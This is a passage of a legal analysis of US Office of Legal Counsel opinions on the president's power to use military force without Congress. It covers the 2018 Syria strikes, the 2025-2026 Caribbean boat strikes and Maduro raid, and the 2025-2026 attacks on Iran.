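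The administration published no formal legal argument in 2017, but its press guidance for spokespeople called the domestic legal basis "very similar" to the one for Libya. After a watchdog group, Protect Democracy, sued, the government disclosed that its lawyers had written a seven-page memorandum, probably on the day of the attack. It kept the contents secret, according to WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says*, a New York Times report. Protect Democracy's *Congress must demand Syria war powers memo* notes that the court found "no indication that the President was briefed on the legal basis for the strike". Trump may therefore have ordered the attack without considering the law.

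On April 7, 2018, Syrian forces used chlorine, and perhaps sarin, in the Damascus suburb of Duma, killing dozens of people and injuring hundreds. Six days later the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites. One was the Barzeh Research and Development Center near Damascus, where Syria researched, produced and tested chemical and biological weapons. The other two were a storage facility and a bunker at Him Shinshar, near Homs. The strike lasted two minutes, according to Shaikh's *US, UK, France Launch Joint Missile Strike on Syria* (2018), although the whole operation took several hours.

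The Office of Legal Counsel wrote that "the United States launched 105 missiles from naval platforms". This is wrong, as the briefing it cites shows. At that briefing, held by the Department of Defense (2018), Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie gave the weapons used against each target, and 105 is the total for all three countries:

| Target | United States | Britain | France | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
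| Barzeh research center | 76 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Him Shinshar storage facility | 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 |
| Him Shinshar bunker | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 85 | 8 | 12 | 105 |

Nineteen of the 85 American missiles came from two B-1 bombers, which US fighters escorted to the launch point. OLC's mistake probably does not affect its conclusion, because the American attack was smaller than OLC stated. But the opinion depends partly on the low risk to US forces, and it leaves out the bomber crews, who faced at least some risk.

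### The list of accepted interests

Steven Engel, then head of OLC, signed the opinion on May 31, nearly seven weeks after the attack, to record advice he had already given the White House orally. In a footnote, he distinguished the strikes from the campaign against the Islamic State, which the administration was conducting under the 2001 and 2002 AUMFs. Some of the administration's defenders had argued in April that the 2001 AUMF or the War Powers Resolution authorized the attack. The law professor Steve Vladeck, writing for Just Security, thought it noteworthy that OLC made neither argument.

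Engel used the two-part test that Caroline Krass had set out for Libya. On the first part, he listed interests that OLC had accepted in the past as reasons for sending forces into danger:

- protecting US citizens and property;
- helping allies;
- supporting the United Nations;
- promoting regional stability;
- mitigating humanitarian disasters, which he said OLC had added "in recent years".

The last item came from the December 2014 opinion on Iraq, which was still unpublished. Trump had relied on that interest and two others, regional stability and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons.

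Engel wrote that OLC sets out the president's reasons for using force and compares them with earlier cases. It does not aim "to evaluate the worth of the interests at stake", which he called "a question more of policy than of law". He added that OLC "would not expect" a president to use force without a substantial basis for believing it necessary. Krass had also deferred to the president, but Engel was more explicit that OLC would not judge whether an interest was important enough to justify an attack.

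He also claimed that Article II "by its terms" lets the president direct forces in engagements needed to advance national interests abroad. Article II contains nothing about national interests, so that part of the claim comes from practice and earlier executive branch opinions.

On regional stability, Engel argued that Syria's use of chemical weapons made it more likely that other governments or terrorist groups would obtain them or follow its example. He also described the civil war's wider damage, including the growth of the Islamic State, more than 5 million refugees in neighboring countries, and the greater presence of Russia and Iran. Most of that damage came from a war that Assad fought mainly with conventional weapons. The day after the attack, the Pentagon said its aim in Syria was still to defeat the Islamic State and it did not seek to depose Assad. The attack could therefore do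 little about most of the instability Engel described, and the same facts would have supported an attack on Syria in almost any month of the war.

### Deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons

OLC admitted that it knew of no president before Trump who had cited this interest as a domestic legal basis for military action. Engel argued that the interest was nevertheless consistent with earlier ones, and offered this support:

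- the United States had joined a 1925 protocol against poison gas and, in 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans making and keeping such weapons;
- during the Second World War Franklin Roosevelt said that civilized opinion had outlawed them;
- since 1990 presidents had repeatedly declared their spread a national emergency;
- Security Council resolutions from 2013 to 2016 condemned their use in Syria or called it a threat to peace;
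- Congress had cited Iraq's chemical weapons when it authorized war in 2002;
- Syria and the Islamic State had used such weapons in the war, and Russia had recently used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Britain.

All of this shows that the United States has a serious, long-standing interest in stopping chemical weapons, but not that a president may go to war over them without Congress. Deborah Pearlstein, a constitutional law scholar, points out in *One More Thing About That New OLC Opinion on Syria* (2018) that none of the treaties authorizes force as a remedy for a breach. Presidents use emergency declarations mainly to impose sanctions and trade controls. The 2002 example seems to support the other side, because a president who wanted to use force over such weapons asked Congress and got a vote.

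Engel concluded that all three interests "fall comfortably within" those OLC had relied on before, which is hard to reconcile with his admission about the third. Regional stability and the humanitarian interest would probably have been enough under OLC's earlier opinions, and Pearlstein found it striking that Engel still spent three pages on the new one.

Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor who had worked in OLC under Obama, raised the main objection in 2013, before either attack. He wrote that protecting the norm against chemical weapons was a national interest "of the first order" and might be enough to justify a limited strike. But he warned that it would be "an unprecedented basis" for a president to act alone and would open "a whole new category" of attacks without congressional approval, such as a strike on Iran to weaken its nuclear capabilities. He repeated the warning in Take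 Care's *Apparent Administration Justifications for Legality of Strikes Against Syria* (2017), which analyzed the press guidance on the Shayrat attack.

Pearlstein tested the 2018 opinion by replacing "chemical" with "nuclear". She acknowledged that the reasoning might not extend to North Korea and Iran, which had not used nuclear weapons, whereas Syria had used chemical ones. But OLC did not rely on that distinction, because it named proliferation as well as use, and the emergency declarations it cited covered weapons of mass destruction in general. A lawyer who wanted to justify a preventive attack on a weapons program could therefore quote much of this reasoning with few changes.

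### A short attack and the risk of a longer war

On the second part of the test, Engel gave three reasons why the attack fell short of a war in the constitutional sense. The United States sent no ground troops and flew no aircraft into Syrian airspace, the mission was limited to three targets, and it would end very quickly. By comparison, OLC had approved an air campaign in Libya that used more than 600 missiles and guided munitions in its first days.

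Unlike Krass in the Libya opinion, Engel considered casualties on both sides. He counted the planners' efforts to avoid killing Syrians as evidence that the operation was limited. The missiles arrived at about 4 a.m. local time, and McKenzie said the next morning that he knew of no civilian casualties.

The claim that the operation had no "open-ended goal" is less convincing. Defense Secretary James Mattis called it a one-time shot "right now", and the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Dana White, said what happened next depended on Assad. Engel noted that the 2017 attack had not fully dissuaded Syria, so deterrence might require attacking again each time Assad used gas. McKenzie also said some of the program remained. OLC still judged the 2018 attack in isolation. Obama's 2014 strikes in Iraq had raised the same problem.

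Engel looked beyond the first night in one respect, writing that OLC had considered the risk of a broader conflict with Syria "or its allies, such as Russia and Iran". He relied on Walter Dellinger's 1994 letter on Haiti, under which the president could take into account how likely US forces were to meet serious resistance. Engel added that some risk of escalation does not make an operation a war, so OLC had to consider how likely escalation was and what the military was doing to prevent it.

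OLC "reviewed materials" supporting the advice it received that escalation was unlikely. Engel did not say who gave the advice or describe the materials. He then listed the precautions:

- The planners chose sites closely tied to the chemical program, so that Assad would not take the attack as an attempt to overthrow him.
- They chose targets and a time of day that would keep civilian deaths low, which made Syrian retaliation less likely.
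- They avoided places where the attack might hit Russian soldiers.
- They used an existing channel with the Russian military to "deconflict" the airspace, meaning to keep the two countries' forces from running into each other.

On the last precaution, McKenzie said in his briefing that the United States had made "no agreements with the Russians before the strikes". Syria fired more than 40 air-defense missiles, most of them after the last allied missile had landed, and Russia did not use its air defenses. The forecast was right, at least in the short run.

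Engel's approach improves on the Libya opinion, in which Krass said little about retaliation. WRAL reported that Lederman praised this part of the 2018 opinion. But Engel named Iran as a possible opponent without listing any precaution aimed at it. He also did not say how likely a wider war would have to be before the president needed a congressional vote, or whether the answer changes when the other side has nuclear weapons. A one percent chance of fighting Russia is arguably more serious than a large chance of a few more nights of missiles over Damascus. OLC could have asked for a vote because of that risk without predicting a war with Russia.

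Lederman also saw a "tension" in Engel's use of history, because his list of precedents includes Harry Truman's decision to fight in Korea. If a president may start a war of that size without Congress, there is little reason to ask whether two minutes of missile strikes might escalate. But Engel wrote elsewhere in the opinion that Congress's powers "oblige" a president to seek approval before taking the country into a war. This is firmer than Krass's statement that a war "may require" approval, which he also quoted.

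Senator Tim Kaine rejected the argument entirely, asking whether any American would doubt that a foreign country's missiles landing on US soil were an act of war. OLC can answer that its test is about the size of the fighting, and that an act of war need not lead to a large war. But Kaine's example shows that size is an incomplete measure, because the country under attack also decides whether there will be a war and may respond to a small attack with a large one. If Congress is supposed to decide when the nation takes that risk, it has to vote before the first strike.

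### Whether the interests test excludes anything

Five days after Engel signed the opinion, Bradley and Goldsmith (2018) argued in *OLC's Meaningless 'National Interests' Test for the Legality of Presidential Uses of Force* that the first part of the test provides no meaningful check. OLC has no criteria for which interests count, how many a president needs, or how strong they must be. Once it accepts an interest in one opinion, it can rely on that interest in the next. They thought regional stability in particular would "invariably be present" when a president wanted to use force.

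Their deeper objection is that OLC lacks the information, expertise and authority to tell a president that he is wrong about the national interest. They doubt that it could do so even with overwhelming evidence that the stated interest was a pretext. In their view, the only remaining limit is whether the operation is a war, and that limit rarely stops a president who attacks with drones or missiles from a distance.

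Goldsmith contributed to this line of opinions by writing the 2004 opinion on Haiti. He and Bradley accept that practice can establish a president's power to use force for particular purposes, such as rescuing Americans. But they object that OLC treats each past operation as an example of a general power to protect national interests, "whatever those interests might happen to be".

Lederman had described a stricter version of the test, which would exclude some attacks because the interest must be one that has "historically supported such unilateral actions". Engel's promise to compare the president's reasons with precedent sounds similar, but OLC accepted the chemical-weapons interest even though it found no precedent for it. It is therefore hard to see what the comparison could rule out. The first part of the test still has some value because it makes the government state its reasons, though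 in this case the public had to wait seven weeks for the full legal argument, and the 2017 memorandum remained secret.

Four days before his piece with Bradley, Goldsmith wrote that the opinion "breaks no new legal ground" in domestic law. OLC under Obama had already accepted the humanitarian interest in the 2014 opinion, which Goldsmith learned of only because Engel cited it. Obama's lawyers had also included the chemical-weapons interest in their hypothetical memorandum. In 2013 Goldsmith criticized the Obama administration's reasoning, writing that it put "no limit at all" on a president's ability to use significant force alone. The Intercept's *Donald Trump Ordered Syria Strike Based on a Secret Legal Justification* (2018) applied that line to Trump's attack.

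Pearlstein thinks 2013 is a precedent for the opposite conclusion. Obama argued that Congress should authorize the attack, Congress did not do so, and he did not attack. She argues that if practice can expand a president's powers, a president's decision to hold back must also be able to limit them, or practice becomes a "one-way ratchet". In her view, OLC should at least have explained why 2013 did not count as a precedent.

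The 2013 episode is a weak precedent for either Goldsmith or Pearlstein, although Goldsmith is right about what the government's lawyers believed and Pearlstein is right that OLC's method should count restraint as well as action. The attack never happened, so the memorandum about it did not establish a practice that Congress could accept or reject. Obama and Ruemmler both said publicly that he did not need a vote, and the disarmament deal came before anyone could learn whether he would have complied if Congress had refused.

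Lederman also argued in his Take Care post that a president cannot put the country in breach of a treaty without authority from Congress, and that the 2017 attack violated the UN Charter. The press guidance had compared Syria with Libya, but Krass had relied on the credibility of the Security Council, which had approved the Libya campaign. An attack on Syria without the Council's approval could not serve that interest. Goldsmith also thought the 2018 attack was "impossible to square" with the Charter, but was not surprised that OLC avoided the issue. OLC did not answer Lederman's objection, and Engel's opinion contains no analysis of whether the attack complied with international law. If Lederman is right that the Charter also limits the president under domestic law, that omission affects the constitutional answer. His claim is contested, and it is harder to defend if Michael Glennon is right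 that the Charter is not self-executing.

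## Boat strikes and the capture of Maduro, 2025 and 2026

On September 2, 2025, the US military began destroying small boats in Latin American waters that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. Four months later, US commandos seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and brought him to New York for prosecution. Congress authorized neither operation. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved both in advance, but the government has published only one of the two opinions, with heavy redactions.

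### The boat strikes and their secret opinion

By April 26, 2026, the military had carried out at least 54 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and killed at least 185 people. These figures come from a New York Times count cited by Stein, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, a brief in a lawsuit to force publication of the OLC opinion. The administration says terrorist organizations operated the boats, but Stein, Kaufman and colleagues say it has offered no evidence for this.

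The opinion is dated September 5, three days after the first strike. According to *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), a sworn statement by an OLC lawyer, a deputy in the office signed the opinion to record advice from a meeting several weeks earlier. The White House's national security lawyers had asked for the advice.

Most of what the public knows about the opinion's argument comes from members of Congress. The administration showed the opinion to a group of senators on October 29. Two weeks later it put 20 copies in a secure room for other members and their staffs, The Intercept (2025) reported. Representative Jim Himes, who saw the document in early November, said it was 48 or 49 pages long and relied on the idea of a "non-international armed conflict", the legal term for a war between a state and an organized armed group. According to Himes, the violence has to exceed what the police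 can handle, and the group needs something like a military hierarchy.

If the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, its soldiers may kill enemy fighters on sight. Otherwise, they are killing criminal suspects who could have been arrested and tried. Lawfare reports that the administration also claims self-defense, arguing that drug trafficking combined with other "hostile acts" amounts to an armed attack on the United States. Stein and colleagues answer that drug trafficking is a crime, not protracted armed violence, and that cartels are not organized armed groups in the required sense. Their argument is stronger on the public facts, because smuggling kills through the sale of drugs, not through fighting. The government may have intelligence about particular cartels that supports its position, but it has not released any.

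Even a real armed conflict would not settle whether the president needed approval from Congress. Representative Gregory Meeks said officials cited the OLC opinion when they told members that congressional approval was unnecessary. Senator Tim Kaine read the opinion and told the Senate that its account of when a president can wage war alone was "completely contrary to the Constitution". He also said it misquoted documents from the founding era, a claim that nobody outside the government can check.

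The strikes began on September 2, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline passed no later than November 3, but the military kept attacking boats for months afterward. According to the Friends Committee on National Legislation, the administration argues that the strikes are not "hostilities" because they put no US service members in danger. When Harold Koh argued that the Libya operation did not amount to hostilities, the safety of US forces was only one of four limits he relied on. Unlike that operation, the boat strikes have no allies in the lead and no UN mandate. If the safety of US forces were enough by itself, the deadline would not apply to any attack on people who cannot shoot back.

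The claim that the boat strikes are not "hostilities" is also hard to reconcile with the government's position that the cartels are violent enough to be in an armed conflict with the United States. A government lawyer could say that the cartels endanger the American public but not the forces attacking them, so the two claims do not strictly contradict each other. But the drafters of the War Powers Resolution chose "hostilities" in 1973 because they considered it broader than "armed conflict".

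The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights asked for the opinion in October 2025 and then sued. In March 2026 OLC refused to release any of it, citing classification and several legal privileges. Stein and colleagues argue that the Defense Department has adopted the opinion as its "working law", so the government cannot cite it to reassure Congress and the public while keeping its contents secret. Watzel replies that explaining a decision in public is different from disclosing the advice that came before it. He argues that if courts treated the two alike, officials might ask for less detailed oral advice or none at all.

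That is a real drawback, but oral advice is already common, and OLC first gave its advice on the boat strikes at a meeting. The Justice Department also released much of its reasoning on Venezuela within days of the raid, which weakens the claim that the whole document must stay secret. On May 1, 2026, both sides asked the court for judgment. Relatives of two people killed in one of the strikes have filed a separate wrongful-death suit. They may have less trouble with standing than members of Congress have had, because they can point to a personal loss, but a court could still find that the case raises a political question.

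### The plan to seize Maduro

T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, signed *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025) on December 23, one day after officials briefed the office on the plan. The White House had asked whether, "consistent with domestic law", the president could order the military to help law enforcement remove Maduro from Venezuela for prosecution. Gaiser answered that the president could, because the force would serve important national interests and the president "could reasonably conclude" that it fell short of war in the constitutional sense.

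He also wrote that OLC was adopting its earlier opinions on the campaign against the cartels instead of repeating their analysis. Some of the reasoning is therefore in documents the public cannot read, probably including the boat-strike opinion. The Justice Department released the Venezuela memorandum in redacted form on January 13, ten days after the raid. Its *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room* lists the memorandum among records released at the department's discretion, which are not formal published opinions and may not reflect OLC's current views.

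Officials had told Gaiser that Maduro spent much of his time at Fort Tiuna, a military complex in Caracas. Helicopters would carry the assault force there at 1 a.m., while many Venezuelan soldiers were on holiday leave. Other aircraft would clear anti-aircraft batteries along the route, and an attack on a power station would cut the fort's electricity. If Venezuelan fighter jets seemed to be assembling to intercept the force, the United States might also destroy three airfields. TWZ's *U.S. Was Primed To Destroy Three Venezuelan Airfields* (2026) reports these details and quotes the memorandum at length.

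About 150 aircraft and a force of roughly 200 took part in the operation on the night of January 2. They killed an estimated 75 to 100 people, many of them Maduro's guards. Cuba acknowledged that 32 of its officers had died. At least seven Americans were wounded, and one helicopter was damaged but kept flying. When OLC reviewed the plan, Gaiser assumed that the force would take only Maduro, but it also took his wife, Cilia Flores.

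### From an arrest to a military raid

Gaiser treated the operation as an arrest that needed military help. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of soldiers as police, but Gaiser relied on a 1989 OLC opinion that the act does not apply abroad. Levin reported that conclusion in a White House memorandum, *Extraterritorial Effect of the Posse Comitatus Act*, and noted that neither the Justice Department nor the Defense Department had previously given a definitive answer.

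Removing that obstacle did not give the president authority to act. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a detailed critique of the memorandum, describes how Gaiser looked at statutes on transporting terrorism suspects and found that they did not cover the charges against Maduro. He then turned to Article II, but found "no established, independent test" for using the military to support an arrest in another country, so he put together his own reasons.

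AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) mentions five reasons but names only the first four listed below. The fifth is probably regional stability, which JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) includes among the memorandum's considerations.

- The US indictment accused Maduro of serious drug crimes.
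- He and his associates allegedly took part in many other dangerous activities.
- Civilians in Venezuela and elsewhere might need military protection.
- Armed guards would probably resist the arrest.
- The region's stability was at risk.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Gaiser wrote that Maduro "could be described as" the de facto leader of the Cartel de los Soles, a name for a group of allegedly corrupt Venezuelan officers. But he admitted that US intelligence agencies had "had difficulty corroborating" reports that Maduro personally directed its drug trafficking. Just Security adds that neither of the two drug-enforcement reports he cited listed Maduro among the group's important members, and that one named a different leader. An indictment is normally enough to justify an arrest, but Gaiser used the same allegations to show a national interest in attacking a foreign capital,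 which ought to require more evidence.

The unredacted text on the second reason mentions weapons and Iran, but Gaiser wrote that OLC had seen no intelligence that the weapons would "imminently be used to attack the United States".

The fourth reason explains why police officers could not go alone. OLC was told to assume "as many as 200 armed guards in a literal fort", sent and armed by another country. The guards are a reason to bring soldiers if the arrest is otherwise justified, but not a reason to make the arrest. According to Just Security, Gaiser also argued that using the military was sensible because a failed police operation could destabilize the region. This argument has a similar flaw, since the danger comes from the operation he was asked to approve.

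Maduro had also sent troops to the Colombian border and aircraft close to US ships, in response to an American naval buildup. Gaiser wrote that OLC had not assessed this threat as "sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself", because commanders had not called it a direct or imminent danger to US forces. In ordinary language, bombing air defenses around Caracas is an attack on Venezuela, so his statement makes sense only if force used to help an arrest belongs in a different legal category from force used against a country.

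OLC's earlier opinions did not require a threat, since Caroline Krass had approved the use of force in Libya without finding one. But the justification here relies heavily on the label "law enforcement." A president who could not find a military reason to attack a country could obtain an indictment of its leader and then cite the leader's guards as the reason for sending an army.

### Why OLC thought the raid would not be a war

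Gaiser started the second part of OLC's two-part test by acknowledging that the operation needed "boots on the ground", which he called the type of force most likely to require approval from Congress.

Another problem was that the Venezuela plan combined bombing with ground troops. OLC had approved ground troops without preparatory bombardment for Haiti, and bombardment without a ground invasion for Libya. Gaiser said the plan fell well short of the Libya campaign, which is true if measured by the number of bombs. Just Security objects that he took the permissive part of each precedent and left out the condition attached to it. The objection is persuasive, although neither earlier opinion said any one factor was decisive.

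He also had to estimate how hard the Venezuelans would fight. As many as 75 anti-aircraft sites might lie along the approach to the fort, and he expected its defenders to "go down fighting". But he also reported doubts about the army's loyalty and about Maduro's capacity for significant armed resistance. His argument needed the resistance to be strong enough to require soldiers but too weak to produce a war. A few hours of intense fighting at one fort could meet both conditions, although the 200 guards who strengthened his case for sending soldiers also weakened his case that the operation would not become a war.

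Gaiser thought it unlikely that "even the full loss of the strike force" would amount to a constitutional war. He compared the possible losses with 40,934 US casualties in Vietnam. Vietnam is a very high standard, since Congress passed the War Powers Resolution partly because the country had drifted into that war. Losing a couple of hundred soldiers in one night would also put any president under great pressure to respond.

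Gaiser called the risk of a wider war "the most difficult part of the analysis". He wrote that OLC could not speculate about what the president would do if many Americans died. Officials had assured the office that there was no contingency plan for a large, sustained operation, or for occupying Venezuela if Maduro's removal led to unrest. On that basis, he concluded that nobody was planning a war in the constitutional sense.

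The president's plans are relevant evidence under OLC's test, but bad outcomes are no less likely because officials have not planned for them. Steven Engel had cited precautions against escalation in Syria, while Gaiser relied on officials not having planned for escalation. As Just Security points out, this gives officials a reason not to make contingency plans, because a written plan for a longer war might be evidence that they expected one. Gaiser also accepted that regime change was an "inevitable" result of capturing Maduro, although OLC had counted the lack of such an aim in favor of the Bosnia mission.

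The raid ended within hours and no larger war followed, so the forecast was right in the short run. That outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was small enough to act without congressional approval.

### The Barr opinion and the UN Charter

The UN Charter forbids using force against another country except in self-defense or with Security Council approval. A raid on Caracas does not fit easily into either exception. Gaiser relied on a 1989 OLC opinion by William Barr, who then ran the office and later served twice as attorney general.

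Barr considered whether the FBI could seize a suspect abroad without the host country's consent. He concluded that the president has constitutional power to order such arrests even if the statutes on law enforcement permit them only within the limits of international law. In his view, the Charter's ban on force did not change this because it was not self-executing, so the president could decide whether to obey it as a political matter. The Charter would still bind the United States in its relations with other countries, but a president who violated it would not be breaking American law.

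Critics dispute the last step. According to Just Security's summary, the law professor Ryan Goodman argues that Barr confuses a court's power to enforce a treaty with the president's duty to obey it, which can exist even when a court cannot enforce the treaty. The Constitution calls treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Senator Durbin has asked the Justice Department to rescind the opinion because it lets a president unilaterally "override" the Charter, which he considers the main international limit on presidential war-making.

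Goodman's distinction is sound. A judge might refuse to stop an attack because a treaty is not self-executing, but that alone does not show that the president is free to order the attack. Barr's defenders can reply that a treaty that needs a statute to take effect in US law is not yet among the laws the president must execute. The courts have not settled this. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*, makes the narrower point, which is hard to answer, that Gaiser did not explain why an opinion about FBI arrests should govern an operation with fleets of military aircraft and a naval armada.

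Adopting Barr's view allowed Gaiser to leave undecided whether the raid complied with international law. He wrote that the question was "unnecessary" to the one he had been asked, and that OLC had "not reached a definitive conclusion" about it. These statements contradict a Lawfare summary, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026), which described the memorandum as also finding the raid consistent with international law.

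Just Security suspects that Gaiser avoided the international law question because he had no good answer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* says he had plausible arguments. The Obama administration had defended drone strikes on terrorists in countries that were "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and similar reasoning about drug gangs could support the raid. But that argument requires an attack on the United States, and Gaiser's own concessions about Maduro would have made one hard to show. The White House's choice of question also mattered. Before the memorandum came out, Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* had warned that OLC answers only what the White House asks.

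The opinion still addressed international law in two places. Gaiser accepted that the raid would be an "armed conflict" under international law, so the troops had to follow the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Their protection from criminal charges partly depended on following those rules. He also cited *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), in which the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a man whose abduction from Mexico US agents had arranged. An unlawful seizure would therefore not necessarily end Maduro's prosecution.

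In the same discussion, he defended the boat strikes by saying that civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" take a direct part in hostilities and can be killed. The international lawyers Charlie Trumbull and Michael Schmitt reject this in Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*. They warn that the same standard would allow an enemy to kill American civilians who make weapons or supply the military. If the secret boat-strike opinion uses that standard, a central step in its argument is very weak.

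### Who decides whether it is a war

In the Libya opinion, Krass had deferred to the president on the first part of the test, where presidents know more than lawyers. Gaiser extended that deference to the second part, writing that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war in the constitutional sense. Just Security argues that OLC was then describing what the president could decide instead of deciding the legal question itself.

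Whether a predicted battle is a war in the constitutional sense is a question of law. Gaiser's defenders can fairly say that the answer depended on the prediction, and that lawyers should not pretend to know how a battle would end. But OLC's working rules call for its best understanding of the law, and a conclusion that someone else could reasonably hold is a lower standard. The lower standard also weakens the only part of the test meant to protect Congress's power, because it lets the president judge whether he needs a vote.

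The better defense of the raid comes from precedent. In December 1989, six months after Barr's opinion, George H. W. Bush invaded Panama without a vote in Congress, overthrew Manuel Noriega and brought him to the United States to face drug charges. That invasion and the Haiti mission that OLC approved in 1994 were both much larger than the Caracas raid. If neither was a war in the constitutional sense, it is hard to see how a raid by about 200 soldiers could be one.

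The comparison with Panama and Haiti is convincing on size alone, but the circumstances were less alike. Panamanian soldiers had killed an American marine days before the invasion, and thousands of Americans lived in the country, so Bush could claim to be protecting citizens. For Haiti, OLC had relied on the elected government's request and on a provision passed by Congress. Gaiser hinted at consent with a single citation but never argued that a legitimate Venezuelan government had invited the raid. Presidents had seized or removed foreign leaders without congressional approval before, but those precedents do not establish that the reasons given for the Caracas raid were enough.

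Contrary to Maurer's view, the conclusion on constitutional war did not allow Trump to avoid the War Powers Resolution. The statute's duties depend on "hostilities", which can be much smaller than a war. A battle with dozens of deaths and exchanges of fire meets even the executive branch's 1975 definition. The raid ended within hours, so the 60-day limit would have mattered only if the fighting had continued.

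The week after the raid, the Senate advanced a resolution to limit further attacks on Venezuela, according to an earlier version of the AP report. Trump then pressured Republican senators, and on January 14 they voted to dismiss it. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* notes that Congress has often tried to push back with bipartisan resolutions, none of which became law. Republican leaders said they had received no advance notice of the raid, despite the War Powers Resolution's rule on consultation. Gaiser had written that success would "depend on surprise", which may explain why the administration told very few people, but the president could have briefed a few congressional leaders in secret.

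## Iran, 2025 and 2026: from one night of bombing to a war

Donald Trump has attacked Iran twice without a vote in Congress. In June 2025 US forces bombed three nuclear facilities in one night. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a far larger campaign, and in early December US forces were still blockading Iranian ports. The 2025 raid resembles operations that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved before. The 2026 war is a much harder case, because if a president can start it alone under OLC's two-part test, it is difficult to imagine a bombing campaign that would fail the test.

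### The raid on three nuclear facilities

Israel was already fighting Iran when the United States joined. Soon after the US bombing, Trump pressed Israel into a ceasefire, according to Anderson's *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (2026).

Trump gave his legal basis in a report to Congress, quoted in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*. He cited his constitutional powers as Commander in Chief and Chief Executive, and wrote that the strikes advanced "vital United States national interests", protected US citizens, and defended Israel "by eliminating Iran's nuclear program". It is not publicly known what OLC told him. A year later, in *Letter to OLC* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026), 38 Democratic senators were still asking Trump for "any OLC opinion" that justified using force against Iran without Congress.

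The raid passes OLC's test fairly easily. Most of Steven Engel's reasoning about chemical weapons in Syria also applies to nuclear weapons, as critics had warned, and his list of accepted interests already included helping allies. The raid was also limited in size, with three targets and no ground troops, and was over in a night. Shortly before it, Anderson had written that the executive branch's usual legal views could accommodate a limited air strike on a nuclear facility, but were "much more skeptical" of a broader campaign to force regime change.

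Trump's statements made the operation sound bigger. He called the fighting a "12 DAY WAR", demanded Iran's "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER" and kept regime change open as an objective. Executive Functions, in a piece by someone who had been involved in the Obama administration's legal defense of the Libya campaign, called Trump's legal arguments weak and criticized the administration for largely cutting Democrats out of its consultations. Much of what Trump said also concerned Israel's war, while OLC's test is about the planned US operation. Still, if a president says he wants surrender, his lawyers have less reason to expect that one night of bombing will be enough.

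The main dispute was over using force to prevent an attack that was not yet imminent. In the passages quoted from his report, Trump did not claim that Iran was about to attack the United States. OLC's test does not require an imminent attack, so this mattered mostly under international law, where the usual view is that self-defense requires an attack that is under way or imminent. In April 2026 the State Department argued that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before a hostile state has a nuclear weapon. That may be right as strategy, but if a president acts that early, there will often be time for Congress to vote first.

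Prevention also makes it hard to say when an operation is finished. Iran could try to rebuild what the bombers destroyed, so "eliminating" the program might take repeated attacks. Eight months after the raid, Trump bombed Iran again, partly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

Six days after the raid, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against Tim Kaine's resolution to block further action without authorization. Republican Rand Paul voted for it and Democrat John Fetterman against it, according to Iran Front Page's *US Senate refutes limiting Trump's military authority on Iran*. House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional.

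### A campaign planned to last for weeks

The United States and Iran were negotiating again in early 2026. Trump and Israel's leaders concluded that the talks had reached an impasse, and their countries attacked Iran on February 28. One of the opening strikes hit a meeting in Tehran and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with more than 40 senior security officials.

The official US aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces a State Department statement listing these aims. Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government, according to The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*.

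Trump called the operation "massive and ongoing", and officials warned that it might last several more weeks or longer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States could "sustain this fight easily for as long as we need to", according to KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on US targets, Israel and several Gulf countries, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

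The first phase lasted a little over five weeks. Trump ordered a ceasefire on April 7, and it took effect the next day. The US resumed strikes on July 7 and by July 22 had carried them out 12 nights in a row, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

Thirteen US service members had died by early May, and 18 by late July. The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group that opposes the war, said in September that at least 3,600 Iranians had been killed, according to Truthout's *Iranian American Organization Sues Trump to Demand End to War on Iran*. Senator Richard Blumenthal put the war's cost at $48.3 billion as of November. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* notes that this figure is unaudited. By July the administration had asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, according to Common Dreams'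 *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*.

### What the administration has published about the law

In a March 2 report to Congress, Trump again relied on Article II, not the 2001 AUMF. He said the strikes protected US forces and the homeland, defended allies including Israel, and served national interests such as "the free flow of maritime commerce through the Strait of Hormuz". He added that US forces "remain postured to take further action", according to Manes, an editor at Lawfare.

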